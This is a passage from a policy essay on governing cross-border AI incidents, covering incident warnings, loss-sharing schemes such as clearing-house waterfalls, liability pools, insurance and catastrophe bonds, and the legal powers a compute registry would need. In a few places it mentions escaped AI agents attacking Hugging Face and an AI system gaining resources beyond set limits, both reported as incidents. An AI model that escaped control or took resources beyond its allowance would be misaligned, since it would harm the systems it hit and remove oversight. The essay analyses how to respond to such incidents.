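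Older regimes also have the advantage that other countries can often detect what a government fails to report. Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Nobody has an equivalent detector for a misbehaving AI model. The closest substitute is a report from a victim, such as Hugging Face, so a utility that received reports only from the governments of countries with large developers would lose its best check on those governments.

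### Sending the warning

An international utility can pass on only the reports it receives. California may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The list includes no foreign government or international body. A report filed in California would probably have to go through the federal government to reach the EU or Singapore, unless the company sent it there itself.

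The utility would also have to decide how much to tell each recipient. A warning about the Moltbook fault would help other agent platforms check their databases, but it would also show thieves where to look. The utility could send technical details first to the firms that could fix the fault, and a shorter notice to governments. To escalate an incident, the utility would go further and ask particular countries to act.

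The speed of an incident limits how much shared reporting can help. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, attackers went undetected for about 14 months while a compromised update reached around 18,000 organisations, and shared reports might have exposed them earlier. The NotPetya malware, which caused over $10 billion in damage, spread almost instantly, too fast for any committee to warn people in time. For AI failures that move that fast, firms would need automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. The utility could help only with the clean-up and with preventing the next failure.

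### Follow-up

After sending a warning, the utility would have to find out whether it had worked. Staff would ask the developer whether it had withdrawn the faulty version and ask the affected countries whether the harm had stopped. They would revise the grade as they learned more, and add late discoveries such as the four other services in the OpenAI case.

For this stage, GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must preserve for them. It also recommends better ways of attributing agents to their operators, which would help answer the question Hugging Face faced in July. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had done it and share the lessons across the industry. GovAI also suggests trying a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies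 from some liability if they report early and candidly.

An international utility couldn't do most of this by itself, because only governments can order a company to keep its logs or admit an investigator. But it could keep a public list of open cases, which would at least make it awkward to leave one unresolved.

### First attempts

Gomez and colleagues found no existing arrangement that is mandatory, international and specific to AI. The well-developed ones, like the EU's cyber rules, were not designed for AI, and those designed for AI, like the declarations from the international AI summits, have no binding thresholds.

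In October 2026, Singapore proposed a voluntary cross-border pilot for AI incidents. Governments and companies that want to hide an incident won't report it to a voluntary scheme, but participants could still use the pilot to answer practical questions cheaply. For example, authorities in several countries could separately grade the same past incidents and compare the results, which would show whether the inconsistent scoring is a flaw in one paper or a deeper problem. They could also measure how long a warning takes to get from one country's contact point to a company in another.

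Others have proposed a direct channel between the United States and China. Unlike a clearing utility, it would mainly serve to keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If escaped American AI agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, the victim would have seen a large, skilled intrusion from the United States, and more than a week might have passed before anyone could explain it. A short message saying "these are ours, they are out of control, and we are stopping them" would need no common definition or severity scale. But the other side might not believe it, because a government that was spying could send the same message.

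The Chinese and US governments have each given some official support to parts of this. Wei and Heim note that a 2025 Chinese foreign ministry plan backs global threat-information sharing and emergency response mechanisms, though it is unclear how China would put this into practice. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, mainly security ones. Neither government would be likely to use the channel to report deliberate operations such as the espionage that Anthropic uncovered. A channel limited to accidents would exclude such operations but could still have carried a warning about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

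## How the losses from a systemic incident would be shared

A warning can stop an AI failure from spreading, but somebody still has to pay for the damage already done. If a clearing utility covered those losses, its members would have to agree in advance who pays first and who pays when that party's money runs out. Financial clearing houses already have such rules and have had to use them.

### The default waterfall

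When a member goes bankrupt, the clearing house still owes money to everyone on the other side of that member's trades. It pays from several pots in a fixed order, which the industry calls the default waterfall. Article 45 of *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets the order for the first four:

1. the failed member's margin, which is the collateral it deposited against its own trades
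2. the failed member's contribution to a common default fund
3. a set amount of the clearing house's own capital
4. the surviving members' contributions to the default fund

The clearing house can't use the margin that surviving members posted for their own trades. If the fund runs out, it can call on the survivors for more, typically capped at one to three times each member's original contribution. After that, its options include reducing payouts on winning trades and terminating contracts, both of which *End of the Waterfall* discusses.

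The table shows how two losses would run through the layers. All the figures are invented.

| Layer | Available | Loss of 100 | Loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed member's margin | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Failed member's fund contribution | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clearing house's own capital | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Survivors' fund contributions | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Further calls on survivors | 40 | 0 | 25 |

Each layer gives somebody a reason to be careful. McPartland and Lewis (2017) argue in *The Goldilocks Problem* that if the clearing house paid for all losses, members would have little reason to watch its risk management or each other. If the members paid for everything, they would watch closely, but they might also set entry standards so strict that new firms could hardly join. The clearing house's own contribution also protects members from small failures. Members lacked this protection in December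 2013, when a South Korean firm, HanMag Securities, lost about $39.6 million in under two minutes because it had entered the wrong maturity for some options. Korea's exchange had to contribute only to losses above $190 million, so the other members, including many of the world's largest banks, had to cover the whole loss.

A larger default tested the waterfall in 2018. On 10 September, the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened 17 times more than it had on average in earlier sessions. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader who lost money on the move, failed to meet a demand for more margin. According to *Deconstructing default*, an article from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, a loss of €114 million remained after Nasdaq Clearing auctioned his positions. Nasdaq paid €7 million and the members' fund paid €107 million, or 94% of the total. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information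 regarding Member Default* (2018) reports that members were sent notices on 13 September to refill the fund by the 17th.

### What carries over to AI

Netting would barely reduce AI losses, because they run mostly one way, and margin would also be hard to apply. A clearing house can recalculate a member's margin during the day because its trades have current market prices. There is no market price for the chance that a model will corrupt billing records in ten countries, so any deposit demanded from its developer would be partly a guess. The auction has no equivalent for AI losses. Selling a failed trader's positions establishes the size of the loss within days, but the injured firms in the made-up case might still be finding corrupted records months later.

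Mutualisation carries over from clearing houses because it only needs a group of firms willing or obliged to pay for one another's losses. A clearing utility could also copy the standard terms that every clearing house member signs, which define what counts as a default and what each member then owes. For AI incidents, these terms might set a fixed advance for each day that a firm can't bill its customers, with the full claim settled later.

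Standard terms would make fast settlement possible if the money had already been set aside. McPartland and Lewis want a clearing house to keep its own contribution on deposit at a central bank, since it might otherwise have to raise the money during a crisis. An AI utility with even a small reserve of this kind could pay for minor incidents without asking anyone else for money.

### When one flaw hits every member

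Mutualisation works best when members fail one at a time. Suppose each of four developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster it can't pay for. If the risks are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about one in 1,700. If all four depend on the same flawed component, the chance that they fail together could be as high as one in 100, and no member would be left to cover the losses.

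*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers and AI researchers, cites an estimate that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of AI deployments. A defect in one of those models could produce claims from thousands of insured businesses at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. The report advises insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream models until they can insure them.

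That advice protects the insurers, but in the case of the faulty update it would remove the cover the injured firms need. Their own policies wouldn't pay because the fault came from a model supplier, and they might not recover much under the supplier's contract either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that model providers promise customers only narrow compensation because they won't accept open-ended liability for everything others build.

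A pool of developers would be better able to cover losses than a pool of their customers, because a fault in one developer's model could harm thousands of customers but would be only one developer's failure. The developers' pool would struggle to pay if several members had used the same training method or software library. It would also struggle if the incident frightened investors, since the surviving members' share prices might fall just as they had to contribute. Cash collected in advance would therefore be worth more than promises to pay.

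### Making the rest of the industry pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that has gone bankrupt. Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its compute, its models' parameter counts and its AI revenue.

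With compute as the only input, the formula would be:

firm's payment = (total loss − what the responsible firm can pay) × (firm's compute ÷ combined compute of the other firms)

Suppose a firm causes a $50 billion loss and can pay $20 billion. The remaining $30 billion falls on three other firms, A, B and C. They hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the compute that counts, so they pay $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion.

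Now suppose A has reported only half its compute. The shares become 25, 30 and 20 out of 75.

| Firm | True share of compute | Correct payment | Payment if A reports half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| B | 30% | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| C | 20% | $6 billion | $8 billion |

A pays $5 billion less, B pays $3 billion more and C pays $2 billion more. The victims still receive the full $30 billion, so they have no reason to check A's figures. B and C have a strong reason to check them, but they can't see inside a competitor's data centres.

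The compute registry's serial numbers, sales records and inspections could give the clearing utility a figure for a developer's compute that didn't come from the developer. But some leading developers own very little of the hardware they use, so a register of owners would result in Microsoft and Amazon being charged for much of those developers' share of the losses. To charge the developers instead, the utility would need records of cloud customers. It would also need to set a date for the count, because the industry is adding chips so quickly that a firm's share of total compute can change a good deal in a year.

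Outside estimates of compute would be too rough to divide the losses. Suppose the estimate of A's compute ranged from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, as Google DeepMind's does, and B and C had 1.5 million and 1.0 million. A could then owe anywhere from $8.6 billion to $15 billion.

Even an accurate count of compute would be an imperfect measure of danger. A company that tests its models extensively for faults uses more compute, so it would owe more. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes a similar criticism of the fees the United States government charged nuclear plants, which were based on each plant's maximum output. Operators could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely. Friedman's mixed formula has the same weakness, since parameters and revenue also measure size. A formula that rewarded care would have to include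 audit results or something similar.

Under Friedman's simplest rule, the other firms start paying only after the responsible firm has exhausted its ability to pay, as in the example. That could bankrupt a company that is close to an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and models to a less careful owner. Friedman therefore also considers having the others start once the firm has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of its capacity, or when an official decides they should. If they start early, the responsible firm could receive their money as a loan and repay it over time.

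The proposal would not help victims who can't first establish that somebody is liable. It divides damages that a court has already awarded, and whether a court awards any depends on the underlying law.

### Insurance, pools and the state

Other proposals would collect money before an incident. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests three tiers for the United States. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Compulsory cover has an advantage because, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out, safer firms tend to drop out when insurance is optional, and premiums rise for those that remain.

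American nuclear power has had a layered scheme for covering accident losses since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put the present layers at roughly $500 million from private insurers and $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, with the government as the backstop. Unlike Stetler's pool, the industry layer is meant for the largest accidents. With layers of the same size, a $50 billion AI loss would leave the government with about $36.5 billion, or 73%. The government has made a modest profit from the nuclear scheme so far, but it has never had to pay for a disaster on that scale.

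Trout (2024) proposes that the government sell the cover instead of private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a threshold of "effective compute", which is FLOP multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms. If developers learned to get the same result with a third of the compute, the factor would triple, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would count as 3×10^26. This would keep the fee from shrinking as methods improve.

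To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including the developers, about the likelihood of particular disasters. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents also predict what the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a higher reward. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest, but the theory has had few practical tests. Developers would still want to understate the risk because they pay the fee, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating what it owes.

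A fee on training would also miss some models that could cause systemic incidents. It would raise nothing from an old, unremarkable model that a hundred banks use to screen payments, although that model's failure could be very expensive.

The amount of private money available for such losses is hard to judge. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. That estimate is for the whole market, and insurers will sell far less cover to a single developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of about 6–10% of the maximum payout. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

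Governments could wait for a disaster before deciding whether to help, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that waiting can disrupt industries that depend on insurance. Insurers had never priced terrorism separately, and after the attacks they excluded it. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, so planes stayed on the ground and construction projects stopped until the US government stepped in. AI cover is in a similar state. By one estimate, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in policies that didn't mention such agents. Even so, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers a government backstop politically weak in the near term, because no large AI loss has yet forced anyone to create one.

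### Catastrophe bonds and their triggers

Investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and developers would pay them a yearly return. If a disaster defined in the contract occurred, the entity would release the money to pay for the losses. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

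The article estimates that a first issue would provide about $350–500 million of cover if five developers each paid $10 million a year. This assumes that 2% of the money would be lost in an average year and that investors would demand four to six times that amount on top, for a yearly return of 10–14%. Cover of $500 million would be 1% of the loss in the example. The article suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, or 6–10% of that loss.

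Hurricane bonds can pay out according to measured wind speeds. AI has no comparable measurement, and each substitute has a cost:

- A court judgment would be accurate but could take years, while the victims waited and the investors' money stayed locked up.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, would allow quick payment. But it might occur without a catastrophe, or a catastrophe might occur without it.
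- A total for AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but it would also weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two triggers, so that a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. That would assure victims that the money exists, but it wouldn't help a firm that has to pay its staff this month. A clearing utility might offer a better trigger. If it confirmed that reports from ten countries concerned the same failure, the bond could pay out part of the money on that finding alone. Investors would accept this only if they trusted the utility to stay neutral, and governments with injured firms would press it to confirm that the reports were connected.

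Investors also have reason to be cautious because an AI disaster might lower the price of technology shares they own, whereas an earthquake has little effect on the stock market.

The next table applies each scheme to the $50 billion loss, on the assumption that the responsible firm can pay $20 billion, except in the layered scheme, where the nuclear amounts replace its own liability.

| Scheme | Responsible firm | Insurers or investors | Other developers | Government | Left with victims |
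|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30 billion |
| Shared residual liability | $20 billion | 0 | $30 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Layers at nuclear amounts | Premiums and its share of the pool | $0.5 billion | About $13 billion, with the responsible firm | $36.5 billion | 0 |
| Catastrophe bond of $500 million | $20 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 | 0 | $29.5 billion |

Shared residual liability looks best for victims and taxpayers only because the example assumes that three companies can pay $30 billion between them. Combining the schemes would spread the losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues sketch a combination of an industry mutual, bonds, shared liability and a government backstop.

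### Lessons from nuclear accidents and oil spills

These AI schemes are mostly national, while a systemic incident would cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for international models in several fields, including nuclear power, financial crises and vaccine injuries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people for vaccine injuries, including in countries with weak courts, without requiring them to prove fault. Tran doubts that public money should be used in the same way for AI, because vaccines protect everyone, whereas AI companies would keep their profits and leave the public to pay for their accidents.

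The most developed model comes from nuclear power. Two sets of treaties, based on the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the reactor's operator liable whether or not it was at fault. Victims claim against the operator alone, an arrangement lawyers call channelling, so they do not have to work out whether a pump maker or a builder was to blame. They normally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened.

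Two 1992 treaties on oil spills from tankers make the shipowner liable without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An international fund then pays further compensation, up to its own limit. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund.

| | Paris system | Vienna Convention | Oil-spill treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Reactor operator | Reactor operator | Shipowner |
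| Money available | At least €700 million from private cover, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states together | Each state sets its own limit | 203 million SDR in total, or 750 million SDR in states that have joined a supplementary fund |
| Who pays beyond the liable party | Governments | Varies by state | Oil receivers, by tonnage |
| A gap in membership | China | China | United States, which has its own fund |

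An SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The two oil limits come to nearly $300 million and about $1 billion.

Gaps in membership have weakened the nuclear treaties. Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna systems were separate, so victims in a country belonging to one had no automatic claim over an accident in a country belonging to the other. The two worst accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened in countries that belonged to neither system at the time. Payments for Fukushima, made under Japanese law, have passed ten trillion yen, many times the €1.5 billion that the Paris layers guarantee.

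The caps have also proved low for oil spills. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €171.5 million was available for compensation under the limits at the time. Spanish courts later put the damage at well over €1 billion.

The international oil pollution compensation fund is the closest working model for a levy on compute. Its contributors pay according to how much oil they receive, and the fund relies on governments to report those amounts. Some governments have reported late or not at all. A levy on compute would have the same problem, and a unit of compute is also harder to define than a tonne of oil.

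Channelling would be harder for AI because it isn't clear who the "operator" is. In the made-up case, it could be the model's developer or any of the companies that built the model into their billing software. Trout's 2024 paper proposes making developers alone liable, because they can prevent such accidents most cheaply. Tran points out that small companies further down the chain, particularly in poorer countries, couldn't bear the liability, and doubts that anyone can divide responsibility in such a fragmented industry. Time limits would also be difficult to apply, because some AI harms build up so slowly that nobody could say when the period began. Under the Paris Convention, victims generally have ten years to claim for property damage and, since its revision, thirty for injury.

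Tran recommends layers of strict liability and pooled money but does not propose a specific institution. An institution would face too many political and economic barriers, including the rivalry between the United States and China. Not proposing one seems right for an international scheme, because even the definition of an insurable AI incident is unsettled. It is less persuasive for national schemes, since a country can set a cap and a levy without waiting for its rivals.

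### Whether shared losses make firms careless

A developer that expects others to pay for its disasters has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to every scheme described here.

Friedman replies that the problem already exists. A firm that can pay only $20 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion or $500 billion of damage, and today the victims bear the rest. Shared liability would pass the excess to rival developers, which know the technology and could demand audits or common safety standards. The responsible firm would still lose everything first, so it wouldn't become less careful.

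I find the first half of this reply convincing and the second half less so. The members of Nasdaq's clearing house also had money at stake in each other's conduct, and they still lost €107 million when one trader defaulted. Sweden's regulator later fined the clearing house $36 million for failures in supervising him and setting his margin, according to *Nasdaq whacked with $36 million fine over Aas default*. That market had 166 members, so each could leave the monitoring to others. This would be harder for a handful of AI developers, but they guard their secrets from each other, and antitrust law makes them wary of joint agreements. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption.

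Insurers could do the monitoring instead. They can refuse cover, inspect the premises or charge careless customers more. Trout's 2025 paper collects evidence on whether they really do, and it is mixed. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance services but says it didn't fund the research.)

Insurers have sometimes reduced the risks they cover. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Several studies found that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the results. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that insurers estimated about one serious nuclear incident per 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while the latest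 government report at the time put the rate at one per 20,000.

The same article credits insurers' inspectors with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers clearly liable. It also says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold. Insurance's contribution to either improvement is difficult to determine, because machinery also became safer while injury rates fell, and nuclear plants also have a strict public regulator.

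Insurance has also failed to reduce risk in some cases, and has increased it in others. One study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Others found that the insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly coach employers to avoid being sued. In cyber insurance, some insurers have supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, because a written report could be used as evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays but makes the next attack more likely to succeed. The same practice would badly damage a clearing utility, which depends on companies sharing this kind of report.

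Trout concludes that insurers enforce care best when a single specialised insurer covers a few large customers against catastrophes and the law holds those customers liable without proof of fault, so they gain little by hiding evidence. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record. The worst design is a compensation fund that charges everyone the same rate, such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. By that standard, a levy based only on compute would be a poor way to encourage care and would need strict safety regulation alongside it.

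Trout would require only the few leading AI developers to carry insurance for named catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion each. They would not be allowed to insure themselves through a subsidiary, which Google and Microsoft could otherwise easily do. Since no ordinary insurer is likely to sell that much cover, the requirement would push the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly, at a higher price.

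A $2 billion policy would pay only 4% of the loss in the example. The main argument for requiring it is that an insurer with that much to lose would want to inspect the laboratory before anything went wrong.

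## The legal conditions for both bodies

An insurer can inspect an AI laboratory because the developer has signed a contract allowing inspection. A registry or a clearing utility would often deal with companies that had signed no such contract, in countries whose governments might object. Both bodies would need a legal mandate, domestic laws that make companies report and admit inspectors, permission to share what they learn, protection for companies that come forward, and competition law that permits their work. Loss clearing would also need rules for cross-border claims.

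### A mandate

A mandate is the legal act that creates a body and defines what it may do. States can provide one through a treaty or through an organisation they already belong to. Companies can also form a private association without waiting for governments.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and it usually reaches companies indirectly. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) explains that member states could pass domestic laws to make AI companies comply. A treaty could also impose duties on companies directly, but this is less common, and states would still do most of the enforcing. Baker considers requiring members to notify each other before training an advanced system, which would supply a registry with records of training runs, and to warn each other after an AI security incident, which would supply a clearing utility with reports.

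A few allied states could agree on a treaty faster than the whole world could. Baker sees good reason to start that way, but warns that excluded countries might not accept the result as legitimate. In the hypothetical case, the ten injured countries might have no say in a registry run by the states that host the chips. Baker suggests opening the treaty to any state that accepts its rules, and offering new members benefits such as access to the most advanced AI systems for public services.

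Even friendly governments may need persuading. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) notes that France's AI Commission accused President Biden's executive order of reinforcing American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. The paper also describes how long it took to establish the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Seven years passed between the first US plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. Negotiating the agency's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another year.

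An existing organisation could begin sooner than a new one. The OECD already has a common format for incident reports, and its council can adopt decisions that bind the member states voting for them. However, those decisions don't bind companies, and China isn't a member.

A private association, like the non-profit register in the OHGOOD plan, would be the quickest to set up. It could demand only what its members had promised by contract, and its worst penalty would normally be expulsion. It would also be subject to orders from national courts and agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. A Chinese company would have to assume that the same could happen to a private chip register.

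Taiwan would be hard to bring into a compute treaty because most states don't recognise it and it can't join UN bodies, yet TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip there. The IAEA got around this problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under agreements that involve the United States. A compute treaty would need similar agreements, or the registry would have no direct claim to the industry's most important factory records.

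| Form | What it can demand of states | What it can demand of companies | Protection from national courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | What members accepted in the treaty | Usually nothing directly; members pass laws | Whatever the treaty and domestic law grant |
| Programme of an existing organisation | What that organisation's rules allow | Usually nothing directly | Usually the same as the organisation's |
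| Private association | Nothing | What members promised by contract | None |

Each body would need legal personality to hold money in its own bank account, hire staff or sign contracts. Legal personality means that the law treats a body as separate from its members. A treaty can grant it, and a private association gets it by registering in a country.

A treaty body would also need immunity, so that a court in one member state couldn't seize its files or freeze its funds. In the United States, the President can extend immunity to an international organisation that the country has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that such organisations generally get the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activities. A registry's archive would probably be protected. A fund that collects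 contributions and pays claims looks more like a business, so its founding treaty should specify whether it is immune. The treaty should also give companies some way to claim compensation if the registry leaks their secrets, because immunity could otherwise block their claims.

### Powers to demand records and inspect sites

An international body would depend on national authorities to require chipmakers, chip owners and cloud providers to report. If those authorities lacked the power to do so, the registry would list only volunteers, and the companies most worth checking could stay out.

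*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), surveys the laws that US officials could use to track and license AI hardware and models. It concludes that a full system would almost certainly need new legislation, but that several existing laws could supply parts of a registry.

| US law | What it could provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Compulsory surveys of chip owners and developers | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
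| Export Administration Regulations | Licences for chip exports | Covers exports, not most domestic holdings |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Needs a declared emergency that originates largely abroad |
| Federal contract terms | Reports of chip purchases and sales | Covers only companies that take federal money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Confidential business information, without any accusation of wrongdoing | Intended for industry studies, not a permanent register |

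Contract terms may be more useful than they look, because four of the five largest owners of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) sell cloud services to the US government. A clause in those contracts could cover much of the world's AI hardware, though a company could avoid it by giving up its government contracts.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the most direct route. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, but a registry would need regular updates. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that such peacetime surveys would intrude on the lives of business owners and workers. LawAI thinks the main public arguments against using the act for AI are weak, but no court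 has ruled on them.

The LawAI memorandum was written when the government was using section 705, under Executive Order 14110, to collect reports from AI developers. President Trump has since revoked that order, and the section is close to lapsing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It was part of a stopgap that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would revise the act and make agencies report more about how they use it. According to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would also raise the fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000. The present fine is a quarter of the price of the $40,000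 chip in the OHGOOD example, so it would do little to deter a large owner.

Trump has argued that the government can already rein in AI with the Defense Production Act and other national security laws. Experts warn that nobody has tested those laws against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

The US government has obtained a good deal of cooperation without a clear statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners get access, but participation is voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI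 then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, calls this licensing without explicit authority from Congress. *License to model* (2026), a note from the law firm HSF Kramer, is more cautious but also finds that oversight increasingly relies on existing powers and informal coordination. On either account, this arrangement would be a poor basis for an international registry. The government hasn't published its framework for reviewing models, so other states can't tell what it requires of companies, and a later president could drop it. The framework also covers the release of models, not the location of chips.

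Inspections raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand before complying. A rule that made cloud providers hand over customer lists on the spot would probably meet the same objection. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a workable model, in which officials seek a warrant if a site's owner refuses to admit inspectors.

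Checks inside chips would be more contentious. Bernabei and colleagues compare them with the FBI's demand in 2016 that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could decide whether Apple had to comply, so the question is still open. Bernabei and colleagues would limit such checks to a few facts, such as whether a training run passed a compute threshold, and exclude the training data. They also want clear rules on who does the verifying and how the verifier protects the information.

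The First Amendment matters less for a registry, because recording who owns a chip would not stop anyone from publishing. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because computer code can be protected speech. LawAI thinks the government has a stronger case for restricting model weights, which tell a computer what to do but which people can't read.

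The EU has stronger powers over models than over hardware. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act gives it no general right to enter a data centre and count chips. However, EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their size and energy use every year. That threshold is equivalent to only about 400 H100s, based on the power use given earlier for a cluster of 20,000. The reports don't identify the chips or the customers, but a registry could use them to decide which data centres to ask.

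China's government can demand records from companies more easily than most governments can, but an international body would have more trouble getting those records out of the country.

### Permission to share

A national authority may hold a report that another country needs but have no legal right to send it. The law would have to allow authorities to share trade secrets, export-controlled technology, classified material and personal data.

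Companies will resist reporting if competitors might see what they report. US federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so a registry agreement would need the backing of a statute or the company's consent. The 2026 executive order provides for intellectual property protection and limits on use and disclosure when developers show the government a model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Those terms may reassure developers, but they could also prevent the government from passing a warning abroad unless the agreement allowed this from the start.

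Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. It doesn't mention international organisations, so the EU might have to amend it before sending reports directly to a clearing utility. Until then, regulators could send reports to each other, but that would bring back many of the separate channels the utility is supposed to replace.

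Export controls could also restrict what developers tell the utility. LawAI explains that an "export" under US rules can include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, or posting non-public data on the internet. An American developer that described a dangerous flaw to a German analyst at the utility might therefore need a licence if the description contained controlled technology. Published information is generally exempt, so announcing the flaw publicly could be legally easier than warning ten governments in confidence, although a public announcement would also help attackers.

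US export rules already exempt from licensing some technical information that people exchange to disclose software vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. An equivalent exemption for AI incidents would let the utility send a private warning without waiting for a licence.

Some of the most useful information will be classified. The 2026 order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of new models, so the US government may know that a model can break into a certain kind of system but be unable to tell a foreign hospital. The usual solution is to issue a second version of the warning without the secret parts, which might tell recipients to disconnect a particular version of a model that night without explaining how anyone discovered the danger. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already requires agencies to have procedures for sharing cyber threat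 information in both classified and unclassified form.

Personal data should cause less difficulty because the most useful matching fields, such as the model version and the time of failure, don't identify anyone. Chat transcripts and the names of people who control a company that rents chips do identify people. The 2015 act requires participants to remove personal information before sharing, and recent reviews by government inspectors found no violations. EU data protection law treats sending personal data to an international organisation as a transfer abroad, which needs safeguards or a specific legal ground.

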